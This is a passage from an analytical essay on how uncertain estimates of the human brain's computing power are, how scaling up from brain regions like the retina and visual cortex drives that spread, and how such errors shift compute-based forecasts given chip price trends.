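But the networks are also incomplete. They handle small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes, and they don't adapt to changing light. They predict cells one at a time and may miss patterns in how cells fire together. A full replacement could therefore need more compute, and Carlsmith treats the networks as only weak evidence for a high whole-brain figure.

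### Dividing the uncertainty

The method multiplies the region's compute by a scaling factor, and each of these has a range of estimates. The widths of the two ranges, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), add up to the width of the whole-brain range.

Estimates of the retina's compute range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, or five orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's scaling factors range from 10³ to 10⁶, or three. His whole-brain estimates therefore span eight orders of magnitude, from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second, and the scaling factor accounts for three of those eight.

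The scaling factor's share of the spread depends on which estimates one accepts. If one trusts Moravec's estimate of a billion, the scaling factor accounts for all of the remaining uncertainty. If one trusts only the two networks, the whole-brain range is 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, and the scaling factor accounts for three of those four orders of magnitude. It looks like the smaller source of uncertainty only when the range combines estimates from people who disagree about what a machine has to reproduce.

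The scaling factor also contributes less to the spread when the retina is measured consistently. When only its processing layers are counted, the factor ranges from 8,600 by neurons to 320,000 or more by synapses, a difference of at least 1.6 orders of magnitude.

Carlsmith's estimates from the visual cortex range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 4.5 orders of magnitude. The extra compute needed to match human performance accounts for two of those orders, and the fraction of the visual cortex in use accounts for 1.5. Scaling by the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons, which Carlsmith put at 1 to 10%, accounts for the remaining one. Scaling accounts for about half an order if we use the narrower range for V1's neurons and add mass, cortical area and synapses as alternatives.

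| Reference region | Compute for the region | Scaling factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Carlsmith's figures | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Retina, processing layers only | 5 | at least 1.6 | at least 6.6 |
| Visual cortex, Carlsmith's figures | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Visual cortex, narrower shares | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Cerebellum | one figure only | 2.2 | |

All the entries are orders of magnitude. For the visual cortex, the first column includes the fraction of the region in use, because counting cells or synapses wouldn't determine that fraction and it stays the same whichever unit the estimator chooses. It could instead be counted as part of the scaling factor, since it determines how much tissue the program is supposed to match.

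Even the 3.5 orders of magnitude for the visual cortex don't include the effect of choosing a different program. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture, takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from EfficientDet-D7 instead would add as much as 2.5 orders of magnitude.

The totals also assume that both errors push in the same direction, which they may not. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which for the retina gives √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 orders of magnitude. Removing all the uncertainty in the scaling factor would narrow this only to 5, while removing all the uncertainty in the retina's compute would narrow it to 3. For the retina and the visual cortex, then, better anatomy would help less than agreement on what a program has to do and how little compute it can do it with.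 The cerebellum is the exception, because the choice of unit there changes the estimate by a factor of about 150, even with the compute for the patch held fixed.

### What an error does to a forecast

Kurzweil thought that errors of this size hardly mattered. He wrote that if his estimate of the brain's compute was too low by a factor of 1,000, the "Singularity", the vast expansion of intelligence that he predicted, would come only about eight years later. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. He believed that the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling every year, which would make the delay ten years, and that the doublings were speeding up, which cut it to eight. By the same reasoning, a millionfold error would delay the Singularity by about 15 years and a billionfold error by about 21.

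For a steady trend the rule is

**delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)**

Computing has become cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the performance per dollar of the AI chips people bought rose by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, a 1,000-fold error corresponds to about 17 years of progress, twice Kurzweil's figure. The uncertainty in the trend (36 to 66% a year) gives a range of 14 to 22 years.

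Other measurements give still longer delays. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Release prices double about every five years, so speed per dollar doubles about every two years. An older Epoch AI analysis of graphics processors more generally put that doubling time at 2.46 years.

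| Price trend | Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold error | Delay from a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1 year and falling | about 3 years | about 8 years |
| Epoch AI, chips bought in 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 6 years | 17 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit arithmetic | 2 years | 7 years | 20 years |
| Epoch AI, older trend | 2.46 years | 8 years | 25 years |

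With a 1.7-year doubling time, switching from mass to neurons raises the estimate based on a typical piece of cortex about fourfold, which moves the forecast almost four years later. The same switch moves a forecast based on the cerebellum about five years earlier. The retina's full range of eight orders of magnitude corresponds to 46 years.

Kurzweil's own forecast shows the effect. He expected a personal computer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025 on the price trend alone, and thought shortcuts such as specialised chips could bring that much computing down to $1,000 by about 2020. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, a little under a hundredth of his target. At 49% a year, the target is about 12 years further off, in the late 2030s. But if he had used 10¹⁴, the lower end of his range, his forecast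 for 2025 would have been nearly right. (This counts only the chips, at their maximum speed, and treats one of his calculations as one floating-point operation.)

A thousandfold error matters much less to a buyer with a large budget. At the same prices, chips for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $11,000, chips for 10¹⁸ about $11 million, and chips for 10²⁰, the top of the retinal range, about $1.1 billion. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. The scaling factor can shift the date of an affordable desktop machine by decades, but the largest AI companies could afford the hardware for a single brain at any value in these tables.

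### How recent papers use the figures

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain to express the world's computing capacity as a number of human brains. He attributes the estimate's uncertainty, one order of magnitude in each direction, to disagreement about which events in the brain to count as operations, not to scaling up from a region. Counting only the pulses that cross synapses gives a low figure, and including processing in dendrites and slower chemical signals raises it.

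Sharma does not always carry this uncertainty through in full. He estimates that computers suited to machine learning provided between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2024, and converts this to 10⁵ to 10⁷ brains. Dividing the lower figure by his highest value for a brain, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives about 20,000 brains, so the range should start five times lower. He also says in his sensitivity section that published values for a brain reach 10¹⁸, ten times his own maximum.

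The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements for a detailed brain simulation "radically uncertain" and cites a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for the human brain, depending on how much biological detail is simulated. It bases its own estimates on neuron and synapse counts for the whole brain, so it needs no scaling factor, but it warns that reliable synapse counts are hard to get. *Hostages* (2026) doesn't use FLOP/s. It compares the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses with the 10¹¹ to 10¹² adjustable parameters in the largest artificial networks, and describes the comparison as crude.

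The choice of figure has larger consequences in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which forecasts how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist. In one of its worked examples, the world devotes 2 × 10²² FLOP/s to such systems and each needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so 20,000 of them can run. If each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain, the same computers could run 20 million.

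Its author, Derek Shiller, concludes that compute is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds. He uses wide ranges because every input is speculative. In one of his cautious scenarios, the world has about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in 2050. If each digital mind needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all of that compute could run two billion of them, more than the 1.3 billion in his median forecast of demand. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each, it could run only two million, and compute would be the main limit.

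None of these works scales up from a region, so their estimates don't include uncertainty from a scaling factor. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ also rests mainly on counting signals at synapses. The anatomical uncertainty in these estimates comes from the synapse count, which is known only to within a factor of about ten.
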